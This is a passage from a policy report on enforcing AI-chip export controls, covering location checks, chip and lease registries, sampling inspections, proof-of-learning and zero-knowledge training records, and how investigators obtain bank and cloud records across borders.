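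The definition quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes software, firmware, hardware and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so the mechanism need not be a location signal. The Commerce Department would choose among these options. This helps military and other sites that keep their computers offline, but if the department chose ordinary inventories, the law might change little. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The department could still order surprise visits, since the text doesn't forbid them.

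Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September 2026 that location signals would be the cheapest option. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose that power next year, with a licence that each advanced chip would have to verify before it could connect.

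The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The defence bill also included the AI Overwatch Act, which has separate provisions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

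### What a registry would hold

A location check answers a question about one chip. To notice that chips are missing, an inspector needs a list of all of them. IAPS suggests that a registry could record each chip's unique identifier, its buyer and its site or country. For one of Dogwood's chips in Elm's hall in Malaysia, a fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who would supply it |
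|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and public key | Nvidia |
| Owner | Dogwood and its ultimate parent | Server maker and Dogwood |
| Site | Elm's hall, rack 14 | Dogwood |
| Transfers | Server maker to Dogwood, with the date | Both companies |
| Condition | Working, in storage or scrapped | Dogwood, with proof of disposal |

The last field matters because chips do break, and an owner could otherwise report a smuggled chip as scrap.

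Parts of such a registry already exist in separate places. Manufacturers, for example, keep serial numbers for warranties, and reporters used one to trace the rack in Shanghai to Gigabyte. If the records had also included transfers of ownership, an investigator could have looked up Gigabyte's customer without waiting for the company to answer.

Deciding who should keep the full list is harder. Nvidia has the serial numbers and keys, but it also has an interest in its customers looking respectable. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg has reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government fell about 50,000 chips short. BIS can demand records from exporters and punish false ones, but foreign governments may not want a US agency to hold a record of where their computing power is. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry alongside customer checks and location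 verification, but the registry would require an international agreement that doesn't exist. National lists might be the easiest start. Malaysia's import disclosures could become one, although they would not track a chip after it left the country.

### Inspecting a sample

An inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a share *s* of the registered chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

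1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of Dogwood's 2,048 chips, or about 102, have gone to China. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 chips are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 285 for the same confidence. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers, because a sample that Dogwood selects proves nothing about the rest. The inspector also has to give Dogwood no time to move machines around.

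According to the Super Micro allegations, auditors counted dummy servers as real ones. The inspector should therefore query the chips rather than count servers, since a dummy can carry a genuine serial-number sticker but has no chip that can sign a cryptographic challenge.

The defendants could have connected a dummy server to the internet and forwarded the challenge to the real server in China. The extra distance would lengthen the reply time, so a challenge is a much stronger check when the inspector also times the reply. An owner might instead claim that the machines are broken or still in their boxes, as many of Megaspeed's were when US inspectors visited a Malaysian site. The inspector would then have to insist on unpacking some and switching them on.

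### Security, surveillance and cost

PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer argued in 2025 that even a "good" secret backdoor is a dangerous vulnerability. Any new function in a chip's software can contain mistakes that attackers exploit. But a location check only requires the chip to sign a number, and the check can be public and open to inspection. Security specialists cited by TRT World think designers can add it without weakening the chip or exposing customers' work. The objection is stronger against Foster's planned licence, because someone who stole the power to refuse licences could shut down data centres around the world.

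Beijing's concern is surveillance. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip and claimed that the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On the broader worry about surveillance, IAPS replies that the owner would be making a verifiable claim about its chips, rather than submitting to monitoring of their contents. The server would learn when a chip replied and roughly where it was, but nothing about the model. Still, a list of a country's AI chips and their sites would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, so a government could object to it even if it had no smuggled goods to hide.

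IAPS estimates that software for delay-based checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Lost chip sales could cost far more. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for strict satellite export controls in 1998 argues that those controls led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will react similarly, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

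The satellite precedent is a reasonable warning about rules that make American parts hard to obtain. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence, because it covers buyers in China, most of whom could not get Nvidia's best chips lawfully anyway. The figure doesn't show whether a Malaysian neocloud would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a location check. A check could also make licences easier to get, and IAPS thinks better technical safeguards might reduce the need for countrywide bans.

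Trade associations also want testing at "global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test at that scale without first deploying the technology. Starting gradually, with new chips in a few high-risk countries, would partly address both concerns. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds may now provide some of the missing data.

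### A cluster with nothing missing

Suppose all these tools exist and work perfectly. Nvidia has fitted Dogwood's chips with secure keys, and all 2,048 respond to a server in Singapore in under 5 ms. An inspector visits Elm's hall without warning and finds every serial number in the right rack. The registry correctly lists Dogwood as the owner and includes every transfer since the factory. None of this reveals that Alder's engineers are training their model on those chips from another country, through the account that Cedar sold to Birch.

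The registry entries and location checks would look the same if Birch were a genuine Malaysian start-up. Every entry is true, but none records who uses the chips. The same would have applied to INF Tech's rental in Jakarta and ByteDance's in Norway, where the chips reportedly stayed with their lawful owners. Under the US rule of November 2026, the need for a licence depends on which company receives the computing power, as Holland & Knight explain, so a host could pass every location check and still need one.

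Location checks may make hidden renting more common, because a sponsor that can no longer smuggle chips safely has more reason to rent them. An ownership registry would still help an investigator who had found a suspicious training job, because it would show which company owned the machines and should have the rental records.

### Adding the tenant

A lessee field would record who rents each chip and for how long. The closest current practice is a reported Nvidia requirement that neoclouds list their customers and the capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates chips to them. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms. Such a list names expected customers before the chips arrive, so it would not show which customer used which chips two years later.

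Signed lease records could link chips to customers, which the ordinary paperwork does not do. Dogwood and Cedar would each sign a statement listing the chips' serial numbers, the lease dates, Cedar's ultimate parent and whether Cedar may sublet. Cedar and Birch would then sign another for the same chips, which would also state whether Birch was acting for anyone else. An investigator could then trace a serial number from Dogwood to Birch without first obtaining three companies' contracts.

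Regulators could limit the duty to large rentals of a month or more, because ordinary cloud services move customers between machines too often to require a new signature for each move.

Companies would probably resist listing their tenants in a registry, because that information is commercially sensitive. One condition that US officials drafted for H200 sales to China would have required sellers to know who their cloud customers were before shipping. Nvidia's general counsel called it a deal-killer, according to the Semafor report. A registry could partly address this concern by showing tenants' names only to authorised investigators.

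Birch could still sign a false statement that it was not acting for anyone else. But the statement would identify particular chips and dates, and prosecutors could use it if Alder's role came out later. A central registry would also show a company's total rentals across hosts, which no single host can see. If Birch rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected hosts to stay below the US licence threshold, the registry would show 2,100 chips under one name. Alder could respond by setting up three front companies with different directors, which the registry would list as three small tenants with no visible connection.

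## Proof-of-learning and other verifiable training records

Even a registry that named every tenant would not show what the tenants computed. That information could come from a training record, a log that a developer keeps while it trains a model and that an outsider can check afterwards. A full record has five parts:

| Part | Contents | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The weights, and the running averages needed to resume training, at regular moments | They are the start and end points for repeating a stretch of training |
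| Order of data | Which examples went into each step, with a hash of them | The same examples in another order produce different weights |
| Settings | Model design, learning rate, number formats | They determine how each step changes the weights |
| Random seeds | The starting numbers for shuffling the data and setting the first weights | They reproduce choices that would otherwise look random |
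| Identifiers | Software versions, chip types, possibly serial numbers | Different chips and programs round numbers differently |

Developers already save much of the material for a training record, but they can edit it later. A verifiable record has to be hard to alter or fabricate. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

No developer is known to have produced such a record for a run as large as Alder's. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a system on models of up to 2 billion parameters (weights) and calls it the first practical one at the billion-parameter scale. DeepSeek's V3 is about 330 times as large as the largest model tested. Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees but are much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning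 takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

### How proof-of-learning works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known scheme, in *Proof-of-Learning*, to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work that a developer had outsourced to untrusted computers. Someone who steals a finished model has the final weights but not the thousands of intermediate states that led to them, so the real developer can prove its claim by showing those states.

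The developer, called the prover, does the following:

1. It records the initial weights and how it chose them.
2. For every step, it logs the settings, which examples it used and a hash of those examples.
3. It saves the weights at a fixed interval, such as every 12 steps.
4. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and has it timestamped or publishes the signature.

The verifier first checks the signature and the initial weights. The weights must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with their own proof-of-learning. Otherwise a thief could present a stolen model as a lucky random initialization, train it a little further and claim the result as their own. The test is sensitive enough that, in one of the two image-recognition networks Jia and colleagues tried, the weights failed it after a single training step.

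The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. For each selected move it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the logged steps on the same examples and compares its result with the later checkpoint. It accepts the move if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the logged weights, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights.

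The tolerance is necessary because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects the rounding. The resulting differences grow as training continues. For the smaller of the two networks, repeating one step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models, while repeating the entire run from the same start gave an error of about 96% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training instead of repeating the whole run, with a tolerance above the error that rounding causes and well below the distance between independently trained models.

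The runs in these experiments had 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the prover saved the weights every 12 steps and the verifier checked one of these 12-step intervals per epoch, the verifier would repeat 2,400 of 78,000 steps, or 3%. The prover's main cost is storage. For a 500-billion-weight model, hourly checkpoints of seven terabytes each would fill 15 petabytes over 90 days. At an assumed $20 per terabyte of disk space, that would cost about $300,000, or 3% of what Alder pays for its chips.

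### What a sample of steps can catch

Suppose Alder keeps a checkpoint for each of the 2,160 hours of its run and publishes a hash of the whole record. Only then does a verifier choose *k* hours at random and repeat them. If a fraction *f* of the hours is false, the chance of catching at least one follows from the same formula as for a sample of registered chips:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| False share of the record | 20 hours checked | 100 hours checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
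|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | About 300 |

Repeating one hour on 2,048 chips costs about $4,100 at two dollars per chip-hour. The verifier could therefore catch a record that is 10% false for about $119,000, or just over 1% of the cost of the run. Catching a record that is 1% false would cost $1.2 million, or 14% of the cost of the run. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a largely invented record but a poor way to detect a few altered hours.

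The formula assumes that the verifier picks hours at random, whereas Jia and colleagues' verifier looks for the largest moves. The formula also assumes that repeating a false hour always exposes it. If that happens only with probability *q*, the chance of catching the forger falls to 1 − (1 − fq)ᵏ. If 10% of the record is false and *q* is 10%, 29 checks have a 25% chance of catching the forger, instead of 95%. If a forger can invent hours that always pass, *q* is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

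### False records that pass

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Zhang and colleagues disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), with false records that passed verification and took less computing than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang and colleagues found that these earlier attacks often failed when the verifier changed its settings, and demonstrated attacks that needed less computing and worked across different settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both this paper and the original proposal, so the critics included one of the scheme's own designers.

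A record that passes verification is still some evidence of training, since most people would not know how to forge one. But it no longer shows that the prover did the computation. A front company like Birch could use little compute to forge a record of training a harmless customer-service model, then answer a host's questions with it.

### Newer schemes that repeat or test steps

Liu and Sharma's system checks the run during training, which avoids storing thousands of full checkpoints. After each step, it compresses the weights into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes the result. It adds this hash to a signed chain, along with hashes of the data and of the other values needed to continue training. Each entry depends on the one before, so a developer can't replace an old entry without breaking the chain. The system also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. On a 2-billion-parameter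 model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

In tests on a smaller model, the system almost always detected substituted training data when there was enough of it to affect the model's behaviour. Its main weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't extract or alter it, but a sponsor with full control of rented servers for three months would have plenty of time to try to do either.

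*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check training data without repeating any training steps. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so the verifier can test each checkpoint on the examples that the record lists immediately before it. If the model is no better at predicting those than other texts, the record is probably false. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed that sets the order of the data. The method requires little beyond saving checkpoints. Its main tests used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. However, Liu and Sharma found that it often misses data the developer left out of the record, because the model still predicts the listed examples better than other texts.

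Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the tolerance that forgers exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer calculates with more digits than the model will keep and rounds the results. It also logs which way it rounded in borderline cases, so that an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. The two then get identical weights, so any difference shows that there was an error or dishonesty. The method worked across three types of Nvidia chip for an image network with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

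*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the extra digits slow training down and that the auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the work. Repeating all of V3's training would cost $5.6 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. If the developer kept checkpoints, the auditor could repeat a sample instead. Several auditors can also share the task, and Xia and colleagues note that only one of them needs to be honest for such a scheme to work.

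### Logs inside the chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a system for checking whether countries follow rules on large training runs. While a chip trains a model, it occasionally stores a hash of the weights in protected memory. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the weights at those moments. Inspectors later choose some chips, read their stored hashes and ask for a training record that explains them. If the developer has no matching record, the inspectors know the chip held weights nobody has accounted for.

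Here too, inspectors can check just a sample of chips. If a country had 100,000 registered chips and Alder used 2,048 of them, a random sample of about 145 would have a 95% chance of including one that Alder had used. But the inspectors need a complete list of chips, access to the buildings that house them, and chips that keep such logs securely. Shavit did not test the design on a model, so its overhead in practice is unknown. The design also relies on checking the developer's record, and a forged record could undermine that check.

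### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. The developer translates the training step into a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then sends random challenges, which a developer who used a false value would almost certainly fail. Unlike proof-of-learning, this method doesn't require the verifier to repeat any training or to tolerate small numerical differences between runs.

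The proofs are slow to generate because the developer has to account for every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI chips do not handle efficiently. A system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per training step for a modest image network, according to Liang and colleagues. *VeriLoRA* (2025) was the first to cover a method of fine-tuning large language models that changes a small add-on and keeps the main weights fixed. Xia and colleagues' figure of two to four minutes per step comes from this system.

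If the same thousandfold ratio applied to full training, proving every step of V3's training would take DeepSeek's 2,048 chips about 156 years. Proving a random one in a thousand steps would still double the computation required.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well a finished checkpoint predicts a set of texts. The developer commits to the checkpoint before an auditor chooses the texts, then produces the proof. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof can confirm that a hidden model has the abilities its developer claims, but anyone who had stolen the model could produce the same proof.

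*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan. Before training, the developer would publish a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights. An auditor would pick random examples from the dataset, and the developer would prove that it carried out the first step on them as promised. During the run, the chips would hash intermediate results, and a device on the network cables would hash the messages between servers. The auditor could then choose any set of numbers from any step, and the developer would prove that they matched the hashes. Checking 4,605 numbers would almost certainly reveal an error that affected 1% of the numbers in that step.

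The network device addresses a basic weakness of earlier schemes. A developer who supplies every hash can invent a consistent set for a run that never took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their plan would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mainly because the chips would have to calculate in a fixed order. They think a working version could be ready in about three years, but the plan has 13 unsolved problems. One is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, was done correctly. They write that nobody has done this for even a million parameters. They presumably mean in the arithmetic that AI chips use, because VeriLoRA and the earlier *zkDL* (2023) did it for larger models with simplified arithmetic. The plan also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as V3.

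Protecting trade secrets is another difficulty. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally hide the data but not the training method, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the model's design private and publishing only its hash, which would make developers more willing to take part.

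### Four claims a record might support

A record can be evidence that a computation happened, that it produced a particular set of weights, that it ran on particular chips, or that somebody carried it out for a particular party. These claims are easy to confuse because a long technical log with a valid signature looks like proof of all four.

| Scheme | The computation happened | It produced these weights | It ran on these chips |
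|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Some evidence, but forgeable | Some evidence, but forgeable | No |
| Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud | Some evidence of which data the model saw | Some evidence | No |
| Srivastava, Arora and Boneh | Yes, for steps an auditor repeats | Yes, if the auditor repeats them all | No |
| Liu and Sharma | Strong evidence if the checking program is intact | Strong evidence on the same condition | No |
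| Shavit | Yes, if the developer's record is sound | Yes, if the developer's record is sound | Yes, for inspected chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Yes, if the design works | Yes, if the design works | It ties the run to a monitored network |
| Liang and colleagues | No | No, it proves only what the weights can do | No |

A developer can write serial numbers into any of these records, but readers have only the developer's word for them unless something else confirms them. A chip's identity key could sign the entries, as in a location check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes capturing evidence outside the developer's control, which could show which hardware ran each pass of data through a model and when.

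None of the schemes supports the fourth claim. A training step is computed from examples, weights and settings, and the result is the same whoever ordered the run. If Alder's engineers trained the model for Alder on Monday and repeated the run for another client on Tuesday, even perfect proofs of the two runs could contain identical numbers.

The third claim can still help an investigator who is looking for the sponsor. If a record ties a model to serial numbers in Elm's hall, the investigator can use the registry and the rental files to trace those numbers to Birch. Without the record, the investigator would know that Birch had rented servers and that a model existed, but couldn't connect the two. Even together, these records don't name anyone behind Birch.

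### A signature before the first step

Jia and colleagues' log is signed, but the signature shows only that the signer had the key. Birch can generate a key in a few seconds, and the scheme doesn't require it to identify itself.

A more useful signature would come from an identified party before training starts. The party would sign a short statement saying that it is the sponsor, or naming the organisation it is acting for, and saying who will control the final weights. The statement would include the hash of the data, settings and initial weights, so that nobody could later attach it to a different run. A certificate authority, which checks identities and vouches for keys, would confirm who signed, and a timestamp would show when.

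This would prevent Birch from waiting until an investigator called and then choosing a convenient answer, and it would give the host a named person to question. Signed lease records would similarly prevent Birch from changing its account of the chips later, but they would not identify the model. With both, an investigator could compare what Birch told its landlord with what it declared about the training run.

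Under Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan, developers could publish binding claims at the start, such as a limit on the total number of operations. Each step's proof would add to a running count, and the proofs would fail if the total exceeded the limit. The claims could also include the sponsor's name, but no calculation during training could show that the name was false. It would be only as reliable as the person who signed it and the check on that person's identity.

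### If the sponsor keeps no record

The main objection to relying on training records is that a hidden sponsor will not hand them over. They are useful to developers who want to prove something, such as DeepSeek if it wanted to show which chips had trained V3. Alder has nothing it wants to prove, and it can delete its logs when the run ends. Until a rule requires it to keep them, missing logs are very weak evidence of concealment, because most honest developers would have no verifiable record either.

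Governments could change this by requiring a record for every run above a certain size. A tenant that used thousands of chips for months would then have to produce its training record or explain why it couldn't. Al Ramiah and colleagues want officials to review computing logs much as tax inspectors review accounts.

A missing training record is weaker evidence of a hidden sponsor if honest tenants often lose theirs. Suppose that one large tenant in a hundred hides a sponsor, that half of those tenants have no record, and that 2% of honest tenants have lost theirs. Out of 10,000 large tenants, 50 with hidden sponsors and 198 honest ones would have no record. A missing record would therefore raise the chance of a hidden sponsor from 1% to about 20%. That would justify an investigation, but most of the tenants under suspicion would be honest. If hosts kept copies, fewer honest tenants would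 lose their records, so a missing record would be stronger evidence.

The authorities would also have to know that a large training run had taken place. Hosts' telemetry could show this, but a tenant might claim that it had only been answering users' questions. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that work for users naturally divides into separate compartments, whereas training a leading model does not, and proposes protocols for checking which kind of work a data centre is doing without exposing confidential information. If a tenant could neither show a training record nor pass such a check, its claim to have only been answering questions would be much weaker.

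Another answer is to create part of the record without relying on the sponsor. Shavit's chips would keep their hashes even if Alder deleted its files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the information that enters and leaves a data centre. Such hashes can later confirm that a file is genuine, but they can't reproduce a file the sponsor has destroyed. They would show that something was missing and perhaps when it entered or left the data centre.

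A legal duty to keep records would also burden honest developers, who would have to pay for storage, accept slower training in some schemes and trust the auditor with clues about their methods. A high threshold would limit this burden, but Alder could stay below it, as it could with other computing thresholds, or rent chips in a country without the duty.

The duty would work best against an uncooperative or careless sponsor. A careful sponsor would have Birch keep a complete record whose only false entry named Birch as the sponsor. The record would include every checkpoint and the signature of Birch's real director. An auditor could repeat any hour of the run and get the right weights, and could trace the serial numbers to Dogwood's servers.

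## Payments, access logs and how investigators obtain them across borders

Birch chooses which sponsor to name in a training record. Banks and cloud operators create other records of the same run for their own purposes, and network equipment generates more. Alder can't edit these, and investigators can use some of them to trace the run past Birch. But companies in several countries hold the records, and some last only a few weeks.

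### Records that can lead past Birch

| Record | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and bank transfers | Birch, Cedar and their banks | At least five years at banks | The payer may only be passing money on |
| Loans and collateral | The lender, sometimes a public register | The life of the loan and several years more | A lender may have no say over the model |
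| Administrator accounts and login addresses | Dogwood or Cedar, and the tenant on the servers themselves | About three months to a year | Staff share accounts, and relay services hide where they are |
| Data uploads | Dogwood, from its network equipment | Weeks to months | The data may come from rented storage, or on hard drives |
| Destination of the finished weights | Dogwood, in the same network records | Weeks to months | The first destination may be a stopover |

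Bank transfer records are probably the most useful. The message one bank sends another normally includes the payer's and payee's names and account numbers. Suppose Birch's account starts with $2,000. Each month for three months, $2.95 million arrives from Alder, and two days later $2.93 million leaves for Cedar. Birch keeps about $20,000 a month, so Alder is paying for the run.

Alder could break this trail with a mirror transfer. It would pay yuan into a broker's account in China, and the broker's partner would pay Birch the same value in dollars from an account in Hong Kong. No money would cross the border, so no single bank would have a record connecting Alder to Birch. The investigator would still see a stranger with no obvious interest in AI paying for $8.8 million of chip time, and could ask why.

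Records of loans and collateral can show who carries the risk. Companies in Malaysia and Singapore must register most charges over their assets within 30 days, and anyone can look up those charges. Apex's claim on Speedmatrix's equipment became visible this way.

Login records can identify the people who use rented servers. Engineers usually log in with a pair of cryptographic keys, and the operator installs the public key on each new machine. The software that makes the keys commonly adds a label with the engineer's user name and computer name. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, publishes its users' public keys, so a match there could link Birch's account to one of Alder's employees.

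The network address behind a login is weaker evidence. Public registries list which organisation holds each block of addresses, so a login from Alder's own block would be hard to explain away. But a relay service's address identifies only the company that runs the relay.

Uploads and downloads also leave traces in the operator's network logs. Many operators sample only about one packet in 1,000 to save space, but sending a one-terabyte model takes roughly 700 million packets, so about 700,000 would appear in the sample. If a terabyte leaves for a single address soon after the chips go idle, whoever rents the storage at that address probably has the model, though the log doesn't show who has authority over it.

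### How long the logs survive

International standards against money laundering require banks to keep records for at least five years. Cloud logs generally have no such minimum, so operators keep them for as long as they find them useful. Amazon's cloud offers customers a 90-day history of actions in their accounts, while Google's keeps its log of administrators' actions for 400 days. India does set a minimum, but its CERT-In order requires hosts to keep system logs for only 180 days. On a bare-metal server, the most detailed log is on the tenant's disks, which the operator normally wipes before the next customer arrives.

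US prosecutors can send an American cloud provider a letter requiring it to preserve its records for 90 days, and they can renew the request for another 90 while they seek a subpoena or court order. If the provider is abroad, they have to ask the local police to arrange preservation or rely on the company's goodwill.

### What the CLOUD Act covers

Prosecutors obtain records from American cloud companies mainly under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In 2016 an appeals court held that the act did not cover e-mails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. The Supreme Court was about to settle the question when Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts. The provision it added to the U.S. Code, in *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and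 records*, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) notes that the act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". A company possesses the files on its own disks, and it can also control files that someone else stores if it is free to retrieve them. An American cloud company that can log in to its Johor servers from Seattle would struggle to argue that it doesn't control the records there. A foreign subsidiary that keeps its own records is a harder case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) calls the question "a fact-dependent inquiry".

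The act applies to communications services such as e-mail and to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A cloud company that rents servers to anyone seems to fit the second category. A company that leases a whole hall of machines to one customer under a negotiated contract could argue that it does not serve the public. That argument would not help it much in the United States, because prosecutors can use ordinary subpoenas against companies the act does not cover.

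For providers it does cover, the evidence that prosecutors need depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | Examples from Birch's account | What prosecutors need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber records | Name, address, login times, network addresses, the bank account that pays | A subpoena |
| Other records | Servers used, volume of data sent, addresses at the other end | A court order based on specific facts |
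| Content | Training data, code, checkpoints, finished weights, stored messages | A warrant based on probable cause |

The subscriber records are the easiest to get, and they are probably more useful than the weights for finding a sponsor. A bank account number or a login address can lead to Alder. The weights would show what Alder built, but investigators might be unable to read them without a key that only the tenant has, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to decrypt anything.

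### Why a Malaysian host may be out of reach

Dogwood's main defence would be that American courts have no jurisdiction over it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, jurisdiction over a foreign company depends on the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the United States. The CLOUD Act did not change this test. If Dogwood had a sales office in California or many American customers, a court might well order it to produce Cedar's account records. If it only bought servers from an American manufacturer and rented them out in Asia, prosecutors would have a much weaker case.

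Because Alder's engineers control the disks inside Dogwood's servers, even a valid order might produce subscriber records and no readable content.

A provider within American jurisdiction can still object that an order would make it break another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to challenge an order for the content of a foreigner who lives abroad, but only if the conflicting law belongs to a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. In other cases, courts weigh the interests of both countries under an older test based on comity, meaning respect for other countries' laws. The department can avoid the conflict by narrowing its order or making a treaty request.

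The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Each removes legal barriers so a provider in one country can answer an order from the other directly. They cover crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, including deliberate breaches of US export controls. BIS could not use them for an administrative penalty case.

American orders under the British agreement cannot target people or companies in Britain, so they could not be used against a front company registered in London. They could cover a British neocloud's records about a front company registered in Malaysia, provided American courts had jurisdiction over the neocloud.

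### A request for legal assistance, step by step

Without jurisdiction over a host, American prosecutors normally have to ask its government for help. Suppose Cedar is in Singapore and prosecutors want its file on Birch:

1. The prosecutors write a request that describes the suspected crime, identifies Birch's account and explains why the records matter.
2. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs checks it and sends it to the Attorney-General's Chambers in Singapore.
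3. Lawyers there check whether the conduct would also be a crime in Singapore and how the records relate to it. They often ask for more facts.
4. A Singapore court orders Cedar to produce the records.
5. Cedar hands them over, and the Attorney-General's Chambers sends them to Washington.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) reports that Singapore received 988 requests from other countries between 2020 and 2024. It carried out 39% and formally refused 1%. Another 26% ended because the other country stopped replying or withdrew, and 34% were still open or only partly complete. Nearly half of the individual items requested were records from banks, other companies or people.

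Singapore completes complex requests in about ten weeks on average and the simplest in as little as three days. These figures presumably cover only completed requests, so they are a poor guide to how long a new one will take. 108 requests had been open for more than two years, which is 18% of the 591 that arrived from 2020 to 2022.

FATF attributes some of the delay to a legal test. A court can order production only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the records are likely to be of "substantial value" to the case. An investigator who has never seen Cedar's file will struggle to show this. Singapore told FATF that it reads the phrase as "relevant", but the evaluators thought the two standards were very different. The Ministry of Law's *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai* (2026) attributes the slower cases to missing facts and unmet legal requirements,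 and promises to explain the requirements better.

Singapore sent 234 requests of its own over the same five years, and 42% were still pending. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for electronic records.

Informal channels are faster. Singapore's financial intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, answered 97% of the 1,744 requests it received from foreign counterparts. It answered more than 98% of the non-urgent ones within 60 days. American investigators could learn from a reply that Alder funds Birch, but they can generally use such information only as a lead. They would need to request Birch's bank statements again through the formal procedure to put them before a jury.

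### Treaties and the offences they cover

| Country | Arrangement with the United States | Main difficulty for a chip case |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | General treaty on criminal matters, in force since 2009 | The conduct must normally be a crime in Malaysia too |
| Thailand | General treaty on criminal matters, in force since 1993 | Thai authorities must carry out the request under their own law |
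| Singapore | A 2000 agreement on drug trafficking, and help in other cases on the basis of reciprocity | The "substantial value" test, and the conduct must be a crime in Singapore too |
| Indonesia | No general treaty known, but its law allows help on the basis of reciprocity | More depends on the government's discretion |
| China | General agreement on criminal matters, in force since 2001 | China may refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security |

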